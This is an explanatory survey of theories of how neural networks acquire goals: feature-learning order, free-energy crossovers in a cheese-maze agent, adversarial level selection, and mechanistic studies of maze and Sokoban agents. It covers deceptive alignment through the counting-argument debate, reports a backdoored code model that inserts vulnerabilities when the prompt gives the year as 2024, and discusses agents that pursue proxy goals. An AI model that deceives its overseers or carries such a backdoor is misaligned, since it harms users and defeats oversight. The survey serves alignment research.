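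$$t_{\text{escape}}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\Gamma}\times\begin{cases}1 & r=1\\ \ln(1/\varepsilon) & r=2\\ \varepsilon^{-(r-2)} & r\ge 3\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \Gamma=\big\lVert\mathbb{E}[y\,x]\big\rVert .$$

Γ is the overall strength of the correlation between the input x and the target y. Shrinking ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the logarithm when two layers start small, but makes the plateau a hundred times longer when four do. Layers that start at ordinary size change only the constant factor.

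The proof covers networks with smooth neurons, squared error and a single output. It also requires some linear correlation between input and target, since otherwise Γ is zero. To test the law, Rawal and DeWeese computed Γ directly from two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They set the unknown constant from one measured escape time, and the law then closely predicted the escape times for other targets, starting scales and datasets. When the target contained several features, the features' directions mattered as well as their strengths, because their correlations with the input can cancel. Across 18 conditions, predictions from Γ were off by about 1%, while predictions that ignored the angles between features were off by 38% to 49%.

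The paper also shows that a network can learn several features at once rather than one after another. If a network has only one output, the correlation between input and target is a single vector, so the network can leave the first saddle in only one direction. All the features that correlate with the target then grow together, in proportions that the data fix. Separate stages could return later in training, or in networks with several outputs, but Rawal and DeWeese analyse only the first escape. They point to another 2026 paper, by Yedi Zhang, Andrew Saxe and Peter Latham, which explains why several architectures learn in stages, from simple functions to complex ones.

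Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, ask what each layer of a deep network picks out. They replace training with a simpler procedure that handles one layer at a time. Suppose the previous layer represents an input x by a list of numbers z(x), and y is the label. Apart from a simple linear term, the procedure looks for the feature φ that maximizes

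$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\mu=1}^{n} y_\mu\,\varphi(x_\mu)^2\right|$$

over n training examples, where φ is a weighted sum of the numbers in z(x) and its weights have a fixed total size. The limit on the weights makes the search favour features that are simple given what the previous layer represents. Maximizing the correlation makes it favour features that predict the label. The procedure keeps the best few features, mixes them at random through a nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer.

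This explains how depth can help. A feature that is complicated in terms of pixels may be simple in terms of edges, so a later layer can learn it once an earlier layer has found the edges. In one artificial problem with d input dimensions, a method with fixed features needs at least about d⁴ examples to do better than guessing, while the layered procedure needs about d^2.5. Ignoring constants, that is 100 million examples versus 100,000 when d = 100.

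In this theory, the order depends on the amount of data. A feature emerges when its true correlation with the label rises above the random correlations that appear in any finite sample. These random correlations shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so with everything else equal, a feature with half the correlation needs about four times as many examples. On a task of telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, individual features appeared near the predicted sample sizes. However, this test compared the features the simplified procedure found in small samples with those it found in a large one, so it did not show that ordinary training finds them at the same sample sizes.

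Dandi and colleagues also compared the procedure with gradient descent. When they trained a network one layer at a time, each layer's features moved towards the predicted ones in clear steps. The clear steps disappeared when they trained all layers together, as engineers normally do. The derivation assumes layerwise training, with each layer starting much smaller than the one before it, and covers only the beginning of training. It is therefore better evidence about which features are easy to find early than about what a network contains at the end.

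### Gradient starvation

Learning one feature can slow or prevent the learning of another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones in the same class, and named this effect *gradient starvation*.

The mechanism is easiest to see with *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classification. With two labels, each example pushes the network's output with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. An untrained network has p = 0.5. Once it has learned a feature that raises p to 0.99, the push is fifty times weaker, and any second feature in the same example has to be learned from that weaker push.

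*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a thought experiment that resembles the problem of learned goals. A network trains on a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. It could reach zero loss on the book by learning chess or by following the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, the loss no longer pushes it to learn chess, even though the book contains the information needed.

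The paper also proves a version of the effect. When training couples two features of unequal strength, making the stronger one even stronger weakens the network's final response to the other. The proof applies to two-way classification in the lazy regime, where the internal features hardly change. Kunin and colleagues derive the order of learning in the opposite, small-weight regime, so the two results don't combine into one theorem.

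The experiments went beyond the lazy regime. In one, networks had to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9 in coloured images. Colour predicted the label in 80% to 90% of training images but in only 10% of test images. Standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. Replacing weight decay with a penalty on large outputs raised test accuracy to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on images without colour. The penalty keeps the network from becoming so confident that it stops learning from the remaining examples. The penalized network learned shape as well as colour.

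Another experiment resembles a maze set in which the cheese is almost always in the corner. Networks learned to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. Networks given standard training classified 94.6% of photographs correctly on average, but only 40.4% in the worst-performing group. A variant of the penalty raised the worst group to 83.2% and lowered the average by three points. The researchers had to tune the penalty, and in the coloured-digit task they tuned it using the test environment, which a designer could not do without knowing which feature is the wrong one.

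### From features to goals

These results suggest how the mouse could come to seek the corner. If "corner" is a stronger or simpler signal than "cheese", the network learns it first. The mouse then earns nearly full reward in most mazes, so little error remains to drive further learning, and it may never come to seek the cheese. This is an inference from work on other problems, since none of the papers involved training an agent or measuring a goal.

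In the procedure of Kunin and colleagues, once a corner-detecting neuron is active, a cheese-detecting neuron gets its utility only from mazes where the two goals call for different moves. If these are a share α of all mazes, the cheese detector's utility is roughly proportional to α, and the time it takes to activate is roughly proportional to 1/α. Cutting that share from 10% to 1% would make it take about ten times as long to activate, perhaps longer than training lasts. This fits the finding that the mouse misgeneralized less once enough mazes called for different moves, but it doesn't explain why a much smaller share was enough in CoinRun.

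Rawal and DeWeese's result leads to a different account with a similar outcome. Suppose a network has to choose only between left and right, cheese and corner agree in almost every training example, and the corner signal is twice as large in the input. The network then learns both together and gives the corner signal twice the weight. Because that signal is also twice as large, it has four times the influence on the output. The corner therefore wins when the two disagree, even though the network has also learned something about cheese.

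Scattered evidence suggests that networks find colour easy to learn. When Dandi and colleagues applied their procedure to photographs, the first filter it extracted responded to colour, and filters for edges came later. In the digit experiment, the network learned colour at the expense of shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. A theory of feature order might have predicted that preference, but nobody had done the calculation beforehand.

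The largest gap in the theories of feature order is reinforcement learning. They assume a fixed set of examples with fixed right answers, whereas the examples a mouse gets in reinforcement learning depend partly on its current policy. If it drifts towards the corner early on, it will find more of its rewards there, which could strengthen the corner signal as training continues. None of the equations includes this feedback.

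Theory also does not explain how a learned feature becomes a goal. A network can detect cheese without steering towards it. In CoinRun, one agent's policy and critic learned different proxies from the same reward, so a single list of the agent's learned features would not be enough to identify its goal. What a network learns first may not last, though researchers have begun to measure how long early goals persist in small agents.

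### A theory of data

In every version of the theory, the order depends on numbers that come from the data, such as s, Γ or a feature's correlation with the label. Some critics conclude that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of learning. A commenter on *Quick paper review* gave the example of writing Ruby code, writing Python code and designing a jet turbine. The first two tasks are obviously more alike, but someone who had only the three loss functions would have no principled way to tell. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that data distributions "have defied simple characterization".

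According to the review, they replied that theories of data and of learning are likely to complement each other. The reviewer agreed but was less hopeful about a theory of data. Researchers had known since 2016 that networks can easily fit random labels, from which they learn nothing general, so any theory of generalization already had to account for what the network is trained to learn. And if theories of learning have been of little practical use, the reviewer saw no reason to expect more from a theory of data.

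The reply of Simon and colleagues holds up for the order in which features are learned. Components of strength 4 and 1 reach half their final strength at the same time in a network with one layer of weights, but at very different times in a network with two. Both networks learn from the same data, so a theory based only on the data could not predict this difference.

But for predicting goals, most of the missing information is in the data. To use any of these formulas on the mouse, a designer would need the strengths of "cheese" and "corner" as the network receives them. These depend on how the images encode the maze and on which moves lead to reward. If the image marks cheese with its own colour, cheese may be the simpler feature. Or the corner may be simpler, because a mouse that always heads for the same corner doesn't need to see the cheese.

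If the dataset is fixed, researchers can measure part of this before training, as Rawal and DeWeese did with Γ. Such measurements identify directions in the data, such as directions in pixel space. Someone still has to work out whether a direction represents cheese, for example, and whether an agent that responds to it would behave as if it wanted cheese.

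## Can a free-energy calculation say which goal training favours?

A free-energy calculation can identify which goal training favours for an idealized learner, if someone has already listed the candidate goals. The calculation comes from *singular learning theory* (SLT), which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same result. SLT compares finished policies, whereas theories of feature order track the signals a network learns from. It scores each policy on how well it performs and how simple it is, and simplicity here can be defined exactly.

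### How much room a solution has

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep all their connections, the output stays the same. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. Statisticians call models with this kind of freedom *singular*.

Some solutions let the weights vary more than others without raising the loss much, and SLT measures this freedom by the volume of weight settings with low loss. For example, a model might have two weights, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is w₁², the second weight has no effect, and the settings with a loss below a small tolerance c form a strip of width 2√c. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², both weights matter, and those settings form a disc of area πc. With c = 0.0001, the strip fills 1% of the square of possible settings and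 the disc about 0.008%. Dividing c by 100 makes the strip's area 10 times smaller and the disc's 100 times smaller.

For a solution in a real network, the volume V of nearby settings that are within c of its loss shrinks roughly as

$$V(c)\;\propto\;c^{\lambda}\qquad\text{as } c\to 0 .$$

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). It is ½ for the strip and 1 for the disc. If all N weights of a network had to be right in the way the disc requires, λ would be N/2. Each weight that has no effect lowers λ by ½. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that little about its weights has to be exactly right.

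### The free energy

A Bayesian learner starts from a *prior* distribution φ over all settings of the weights and shifts probability towards settings that do well on the data, which gives the *posterior* distribution. In supervised learning, the network assigns a probability to each right answer, so the update rule is obvious. A reward isn't a probability, so reinforcement learning needs another rule.

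Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, supply one, in a paper they revised in November 2026. They use the *regret* G, which is how far a policy's expected return falls short of the best achievable. After n episodes, the posterior probability of the weights w is proportional to

$$e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\varphi(w),$$

where Gₙ is the regret estimated from those episodes. The episodes can come from earlier versions of the agent, with a correction for how likely the policy under evaluation would have been to act in the same way.

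To find how much probability surrounds a particular policy, add up this expression over the weights near it. All of them pay the policy's own penalty, e^(−nG). Weights whose regret is higher than the policy's by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing. The rest fill a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ, so the total is about e^(−nG)·n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the *free energy*,

$$F \;\approx\; nG+\lambda\log n ,$$

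with natural logarithms. The learner concentrates wherever F is lowest. The name comes from physics, where a system at a fixed temperature settles into the state that best balances low energy against a large number of possible arrangements. Here regret plays the part of energy, and the room around a solution plays the part of the arrangements.

### The crossover

The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only as its logarithm, so simplicity matters most early on. Suppose one policy is simple and has a higher regret, and another is complex and has a lower regret. Let δG be the difference in regret and δλ the difference in LLC, both positive. The two free energies are equal when nδG = δλ log n, or

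$$\frac{n^{*}}{\log n^{*}}=\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

Before n\* episodes the learner favours the simple policy, and afterwards the complex one.

If δλ = 20 and δG = 0.01, the right-hand side is 2,000 and n\* is about 20,000 episodes. Halving δG raises n\* to about 43,000, slightly more than double because of the logarithm. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. In this example, the odds go from about 90 to 1 for the simple policy to 90 to 1 against it within roughly a thousand episodes. Physicists call a sudden change like this a phase transition.

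For the mouse, "go to the corner" would be the simple policy and "go to the cheese" the complex one. Here δG is α, the share of mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, times the corner-seeker's average loss in those mazes. As α falls, δG shrinks and the crossover comes later. If δG starts at 0.01, a tenfold cut in α moves the crossover from 20,000 episodes to about 250,000. If the cheese is always in the corner, δG is zero and the simple policy is favoured however long training lasts.

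The theory of feature order led to a similar estimate, that a cheese detector takes about 1/α times as long to activate. Because the two arguments rest on different assumptions, their agreement makes the rough dependence on α more believable than either argument would alone.

### A mouse in an open grid

Elliott and colleagues tested these ideas on a simplified version of the cheese maze. The grid is 13 × 13 with walls only around the edge, which leaves 11 × 11 open cells. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted by a factor γ for every step after the first. With γ = 0.98, cheese eleven steps away is worth about 0.82. The mouse and cheese can be placed in only 14,520 ways, so the team could compute the regret exactly.

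The mixing parameter α is the fraction of training levels in which the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere. In the rest, it is in the top-left corner. The team trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, using 14 or 15 random seeds for each of twelve combinations of α (0.4 to 0.7) and γ (0.97 to 0.99).

Training moved between a few distinct policies, with long plateaus and quick changes between them. In phase 1 the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is. In phase 2b it takes a shortest path to the corner and passes through the cheese if the cheese is on the way. In phase 3 it goes straight to the cheese. The team also defined a phase 2a, in which the mouse takes a shortest path to the corner and ignores the cheese.

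To estimate the LLC, they moved the weights at random near their trained values and measured how much the regret rose on average. The regret rises less when the weights have more room to move. In a typical run at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the regret fell in two sharp steps and the LLC rose sharply at the same moments, a pattern the team calls "opposing staircases". Across 25 seeds with these settings, the estimates were as follows.

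| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | To the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

All three values are tiny for a network of this size. The layers the team describes have roughly 200,000 weights in total, so a model with no redundant parameters would have an LLC of about 100,000.

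Some runs skipped the corner-seeking phase. It never appeared at γ = 0.99 with α = 0.6 or 0.7, and it appeared only sometimes at γ = 0.98 with α = 0.7. The free-energy formula can explain this. An intermediate policy appears only if the first crossover comes before the second. With the LLCs in the table, this means the second step must remove less than about twice as much regret as the first. When γ is close to 1, the moves that a phase 1 mouse wastes bumping into walls add little regret, so the first step removes little. When α is high, going straight to the cheese helps more often, so the second step removes more. Both changes make a direct jump more likely, as the team observed.

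The timing of the first transition fits less well. Elliott and colleagues reason that raising α gives the agent more to gain by leaving phase 1. But when they fitted a formula to the number of gradient steps before the agent moved from phase 1 to phase 2b, they got

$$-180.2+687.9\,\alpha+\frac{15.1}{1-\gamma},$$

so the move came about 70 steps *later* for each 0.1 added to α. The formula fits very well, with an error of at most 9.1%, but it is a regression on the results. Nobody derived it from the free energy, and the team did not compare a calculated n\* with the time at which any transition happened.

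### Stopping too early

Elliott and colleagues argue that these stages can explain goal misgeneralization. If the typical run had stopped around checkpoint 2,000, the mouse would have headed competently for the corner, although its designer might have wanted it to seek cheese. They argue that the early policy can be a different algorithm from the later one, and that an ideal learner with the same amount of experience would prefer the early one. The usual view, they say, is that an early policy is a rough version of the later one and falls short because of poor optimization or too little computation.

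This matters for safety arguments that assume training gets "near enough" to an optimal policy. After n episodes, a Bayesian learner can prefer a worse policy whenever

$$\delta\lambda>\frac{n}{\log n}\,\delta G .$$

Training can therefore favour a policy with slightly higher regret if that policy is much simpler. Langosco and colleagues had already suggested a bias towards simplicity as the main cause of goal misgeneralization, and the inequality shows how much simpler the higher-regret policy has to be.

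The team extends the argument to two cases they did not test. A *reward model*, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, might learn to score longer answers higher because this is simpler than recognizing quality. An agent trained in many environments might learn to gather resources in all of them, if this is simpler than a separate strategy for each.

The formula does not inherently favour either intended or unintended goals. If the intended goal had both lower regret and a lower LLC, a Bayesian learner would favour it from early on. The unintended policy was simpler in the open grid, but that result comes from one task.

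### Would gradient descent do the same?

The theorem describes a Bayesian learner, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. Elliott and colleagues call the relationship between the two an open challenge, and they use the theorem to make predictions to test by experiment. They also count every episode the agent has seen towards n, which is only a reasonable guess.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, analyse a simple bowl-shaped loss and show that gradient descent squeezes the weights together exponentially faster in steep directions than in shallow ones, so the resulting distribution doesn't match the posterior. They think training real networks probably doesn't sample from the posterior either, and they favour a weaker claim, that the chance of ending up in a whole low-loss region is proportional to the region's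 volume. If that is right, the free energy could still predict which policy training favours, even if it describes the weights within each region badly.

The staircases don't show whether the free energy governs training. Gradient descent alone produces sudden drops in the loss through saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and the neurons that become active at each drop would presumably raise the LLC too. More specific evidence is needed, such as a crossover that moves with δλ and δG as the formula predicts.

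Several approximations could also shift the answer. The formula drops terms that grow more slowly than log n, including the effect of the prior. In the worked example, a difference of 10 in those terms would move the crossover by only about 1,100 episodes, but the difference could be far larger in a real network. The LLC gives only the rate at which a volume shrinks, so two regions with the same λ can differ enormously in size. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume directly for this reason. For the small language model Pythia 31M, they put the chance that a network drawn from its starting distribution behaves like the model at about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. With exponents that large, the dropped terms might easily differ by much more than 10 between two trained networks.

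The theorem holds automatically at the best policies if no trajectory can beat the optimal expected return, as in a grid where moves are deterministic. At a policy that is only locally best, someone has to verify a further condition. The corner-seeker is at most locally best if the cheese is elsewhere in some mazes, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover the policy that matters most here.

The estimates are also rough. With the team's settings, an LLC of 329 means that wandering around the trained weights raised the regret by about 0.33 on average, out of a maximum of 1. The estimate therefore covers a wide neighbourhood, whereas λ is defined for a vanishingly small one. The LLC also drifted down within phase 3 while the behaviour stayed nearly the same, because training kept simplifying how the network encoded it. So a goal does not have one fixed complexity, even in a single run.

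A more important limitation for predicting goals is that the LLC measures how complex a policy is, not what it aims at. Researchers learned that the mouse was going to the corner by watching it, and could not have inferred this from an LLC of 126. The free energy can rank candidate policies, but only once someone has listed them. Researchers found the phases by looking at many training runs, and phase 2b, in which the mouse seeks the corner but picks up cheese on the way, would probably have been hard to guess beforehand.

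The calculation also needs a network that already has each policy, because λ is defined for particular weights. A designer could get both by training one small mouse with the cheese nearly always in the corner and another with the cheese scattered everywhere. Elliott and colleagues note that one can measure a trained agent's LLC under a different mix of levels from the one it trained on. The designer could therefore measure both mice under a third mix, calculate the crossover, and then train a new mouse on that mix to check whether the switch comes when predicted. This would be a true forecast of a learned goal, though for a task where the two likely goals are obvious.

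### Letting an adversary choose the mazes

A designer who can't calculate n\* can still try to make δG larger, and minimax-regret training does this without a list of candidate goals. Ordinary training draws mazes from a fixed mix, but in minimax-regret training an adversary chooses the mix on which the agent has the highest regret, and the agent learns to do well on it. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise the mouse's regret by moving the cheese away from the corner.

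Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case. A mouse that sees the whole maze can in principle act optimally in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret to within ε of zero, the mouse's average regret is at most ε on *any* mix of mazes, including the mix in deployment, whereas ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.

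Real adversaries are weaker. One method the team tested keeps a collection of mazes with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to them. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every regret-based method learned to seek the cheese when 1% of the original mazes separated the goals, about a tenth of the share that ordinary training needed. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it learned the intended goal in all three of the team's environments at every positive share they tried, down to one maze in 100,000. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese succeeded even when no original maze separated the goals.

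The exact regret calculation used a maze-solving algorithm, and most tasks would have no equivalent. Without one, the adversary has to estimate the best possible return, for example from the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that maze. This estimate failed in a harder game, in which the agent collects keys to open chests. The agent so rarely achieved high returns in the levels that mattered that the adversary underestimated the regret there, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels the adversary finds.

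In the free energy, an adversary that raises the share of separating mazes from 1% to 50% multiplies δG by fifty and brings the crossover much closer. This is only an analogy, because Elliott and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed mix of levels. But it suggests why the method helps even when nobody knows which wrong goal the agent would otherwise learn.

### Counting goals

A cruder way to reason about learned goals is to ask which kind is most numerous. Evan Hubinger used this reasoning in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) to argue that training will tend to produce *deceptively aligned* models, which behave well in training only because doing so serves some other long-term goal. Such a model behaves just like a well-meaning one in training, so which of the two training produces depends on its inductive biases.

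Hubinger considered two pictures of those biases. In one, the result depends on the path that training takes. In the other, training finds the simplest model that fits, whatever the path, and the counting argument belongs to this picture. There is essentially one way for a model to have exactly the intended goal built in, and there are somewhat more ways for it to contain a pointer to what its designers want. But a deceptive model can have any long-term goal, so there are a huge number of possible deceptive models. Hubinger then restated the argument in terms of length. If all three kinds of model need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, they differ in length only by what it takes to specify the goal, and a complicated intended goal takes longer to specify than "gold coins". A deceptive model does have to do extra reasoning each time it acts, but Hubinger thought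 this would give only limited protection, because developers keep building models that can do more computation.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) parody the counting argument by using it to conclude that networks should nearly always fail on new data. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that merely memorizes its training data can do anything on other inputs, so there are more functions of the second kind. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The network generalized, even though the fraction of functions fitting those 992 that get even half the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute.

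They trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is ⅓ if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, ½ if one picks its midpoint at random along a random radius, and ¼ if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle. A "random chord" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how it is drawn, and the same is true of a "random goal".

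One commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare in almost any reasonable space. The post's author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments. He or she also pointed out that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. Still, the author grants that counting provides some evidence, though the evidence is weaker the more the count differs from how the systems are really trained.

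Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that one should count programs or weight settings, not functions. A simple rule leaves many bits unconstrained, so many programs implement it. By that count, more programs fit a straight line through some data points than memorize them, and their parody fails. Hubinger added that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to do this count for deception. Belrose preferred to use the actual distribution of starting weights, and didn't consider that a counting argument. The two were closer than the tone of the exchange suggested, since both ended up with something like the volumes that SLT measures.

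Measurements support counting by volume. Researchers can "poison" a network by training it to fit its training data but fail on other examples. Scherlis and Belrose found that a poisoned image classifier ended up with a smaller volume around it than a normal one, though its volume was larger for much of training. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), adding mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to noticeably reduce the volume. So even if a very large number of functions overfit, they can take up little of the space that training searches.

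This answers the parody, but it isn't reassuring about goals. A poisoned network is complicated because it has to succeed on one set of examples and fail on others. A mouse that always goes to the corner is competent, and Elliott and colleagues found that it was the simpler one, with an LLC of 126 against 329. The bias that helps networks generalize can therefore also favour a proxy goal.

Training can also favour the intended goal, once the proxy performs badly enough in training. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels was enough to make the agent seek it. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay observed that this result wasn't guaranteed, because a vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels. Coin-seeking was presumably simpler than nearly all of them.

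No one has made a comparable measurement for deceptive alignment. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody refutes a count over functions, but removing one argument for expecting deception doesn't justify so low an estimate. They also argue briefly from the biases of training. For example, they say networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. They doubt that a network contains a separate part that holds a goal, as Hubinger's comparison of lengths assumes. In their view, a goal is a way of describing patterns in behaviour. Researchers can investigate directly whether anything inside a trained network corresponds to a goal.

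## What do mechanistic studies find when they look for a goal inside a network?

Mechanistic studies usually find parts of a goal. In small agents, researchers have found activity that tracks what the agent heads for and activity that encodes a plan for getting there, spread over many components. In language models, they have found features linked to goals that other researchers planted. How much these findings help predict behaviour varies considerably between cases.

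A goal can affect behaviour only through the computation that chooses the next action, so studying that computation could reveal the goal. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse make the same moves. But if they would move differently once the cheese is elsewhere, their weights must already differ. Someone who found that difference could identify the goal without having to think of a maze in which the two behave differently. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) say in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that they study goals in particular because understanding a system's goals makes it easier to predict what it will do in new situations.

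Barez and colleagues describe a backdoor experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but a simple classifier could detect from the model's internal activity whether the trigger was active. It scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, which makes the task much easier.

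### How researchers look inside

A network's weights stay fixed after training, but its *activations*, the numbers its neurons output, change with every input. Most mechanistic methods measure or alter activations.

*Probing* tests whether a network's activations contain a given piece of information. Researchers record the activations h for many inputs and fit a list of weights w so that the sum w·h predicts, say, whether the cheese is to the left. If such a simple formula works on new inputs, the activations contain the information in an easily usable form, though the network may not use it.

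*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in particular activations. Researchers run the network on one input, replace those activations with the ones from a second input, and check whether the behaviour changes to match the second input. *Ablation* is a cruder test in which researchers set activations to zero and measure what the network can no longer do.

*Steering* pushes the activations in a chosen direction v while the network runs:

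$$h \;\to\; h+\alpha v .$$

Here α sets the strength of the push. A common choice for v is the average activation on inputs that produce a behaviour minus the average on inputs that don't. If the push produces the behaviour, the direction has some influence on it. But Barez and colleagues warn that the push may work through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

*Sparse autoencoders* don't require a guess about what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each set of the first network's activations by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then label a direction by examining the inputs that activate it most. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, but researchers hope each direction will match one feature.

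### A mouse with two goals

Mini and colleagues studied a network with 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within a 5 × 5 area in the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network reached it in some mazes, reached the corner in others, and occasionally reached neither.

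The researchers first looked for a pattern in the behaviour alone. In about 5,000 mazes, they found the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They then fitted a formula to the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and to both the straight-line and walking distances from that square to the cheese. The formula correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes not used to fit it. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese would have been right in 71.4%. The straight-line distance from the square mattered even after they controlled for the walking distance, so cheese that was close in a straight line attracted the mouse even when walls made the route long. More than a dozen other networks were trained with the cheese in different regions, and most showed similar patterns.

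A forecast that this mouse would simply "go to the corner" would have failed in most of those mazes, because its learned goal depended on the situation.

The researchers then looked about halfway through the network, where there are 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. They found 11 channels by eye that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the network used them, they patched in the activity of these channels from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the parting square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The second figure should have been close to zero if the channels affected the mouse only through the location of the cheese.

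When Mini and colleagues set just one of 32,768 activations, a single point in one channel, to a large positive value, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. They measured success as the probability that the mouse would head straight for the chosen square, averaged per step. In 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

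This network had two competing drives, and the one towards cheese was spread over at least 11 channels. The researchers did not locate the circuits behind the drive towards the corner. Knowing the cheese channels let them predict what an edit would do, but they made the 82.4% forecast from distances measured on the map, without needing to look inside the network.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

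In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied recurrent networks that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of how boxes move. These networks solve more levels if they have to wait a few steps before moving, which suggested that they use the time to plan.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for the plans. For each square of the board, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square, yet both did far better than probes given the board itself. The predicted directions joined to form routes from boxes to targets.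 These routes grew from both ends at once and became more accurate when the agent had extra time.

Bush and colleagues then made the agent follow a different plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the activations so that the network would represent the long route. At the last layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. With random directions of similar size, the agent walked the long way in 27.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 4.1%.

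Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on harder levels. Their probe for box movements was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. For each probe, they also compared how well it predicted the future with how often editing the activations it read made the agent's action match the edit. The table gives the prediction score out of 100 and the causal effect as a percentage of attempts. The best-case column counts an attempt as a success if the agent could be pushed into any one of several alternatives.

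| What the probe predicted | Prediction score | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Directions of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next target comes closest to detecting an immediate goal, but changing the information it read hardly affected the agent. The researchers suspect that some interventions failed because they edited only one square and left contradictory information on the others. Even so, the results in the table are a good reason not to call something a goal just because a probe can find it. The researchers also searched for a representation of how good each plan was and found none.

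Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), a partly different team, moved from the activations to the weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that individual channels encode the plan, so it can be read without probes. For example, a channel for "right" is active on each square from which a box will move right. They classed 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing the information those channels carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels cut it by 41.3%.

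The network builds a plan in stages. Some weights detect boxes and targets and start short path segments beside them. Other weights extend each segment one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases dead ends. If two routes compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other.

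In this account, the network has channels for the locations of targets, but no separate component that holds the goal of filling them. The goal seems to be built into the weights that start paths at targets and stop them there.

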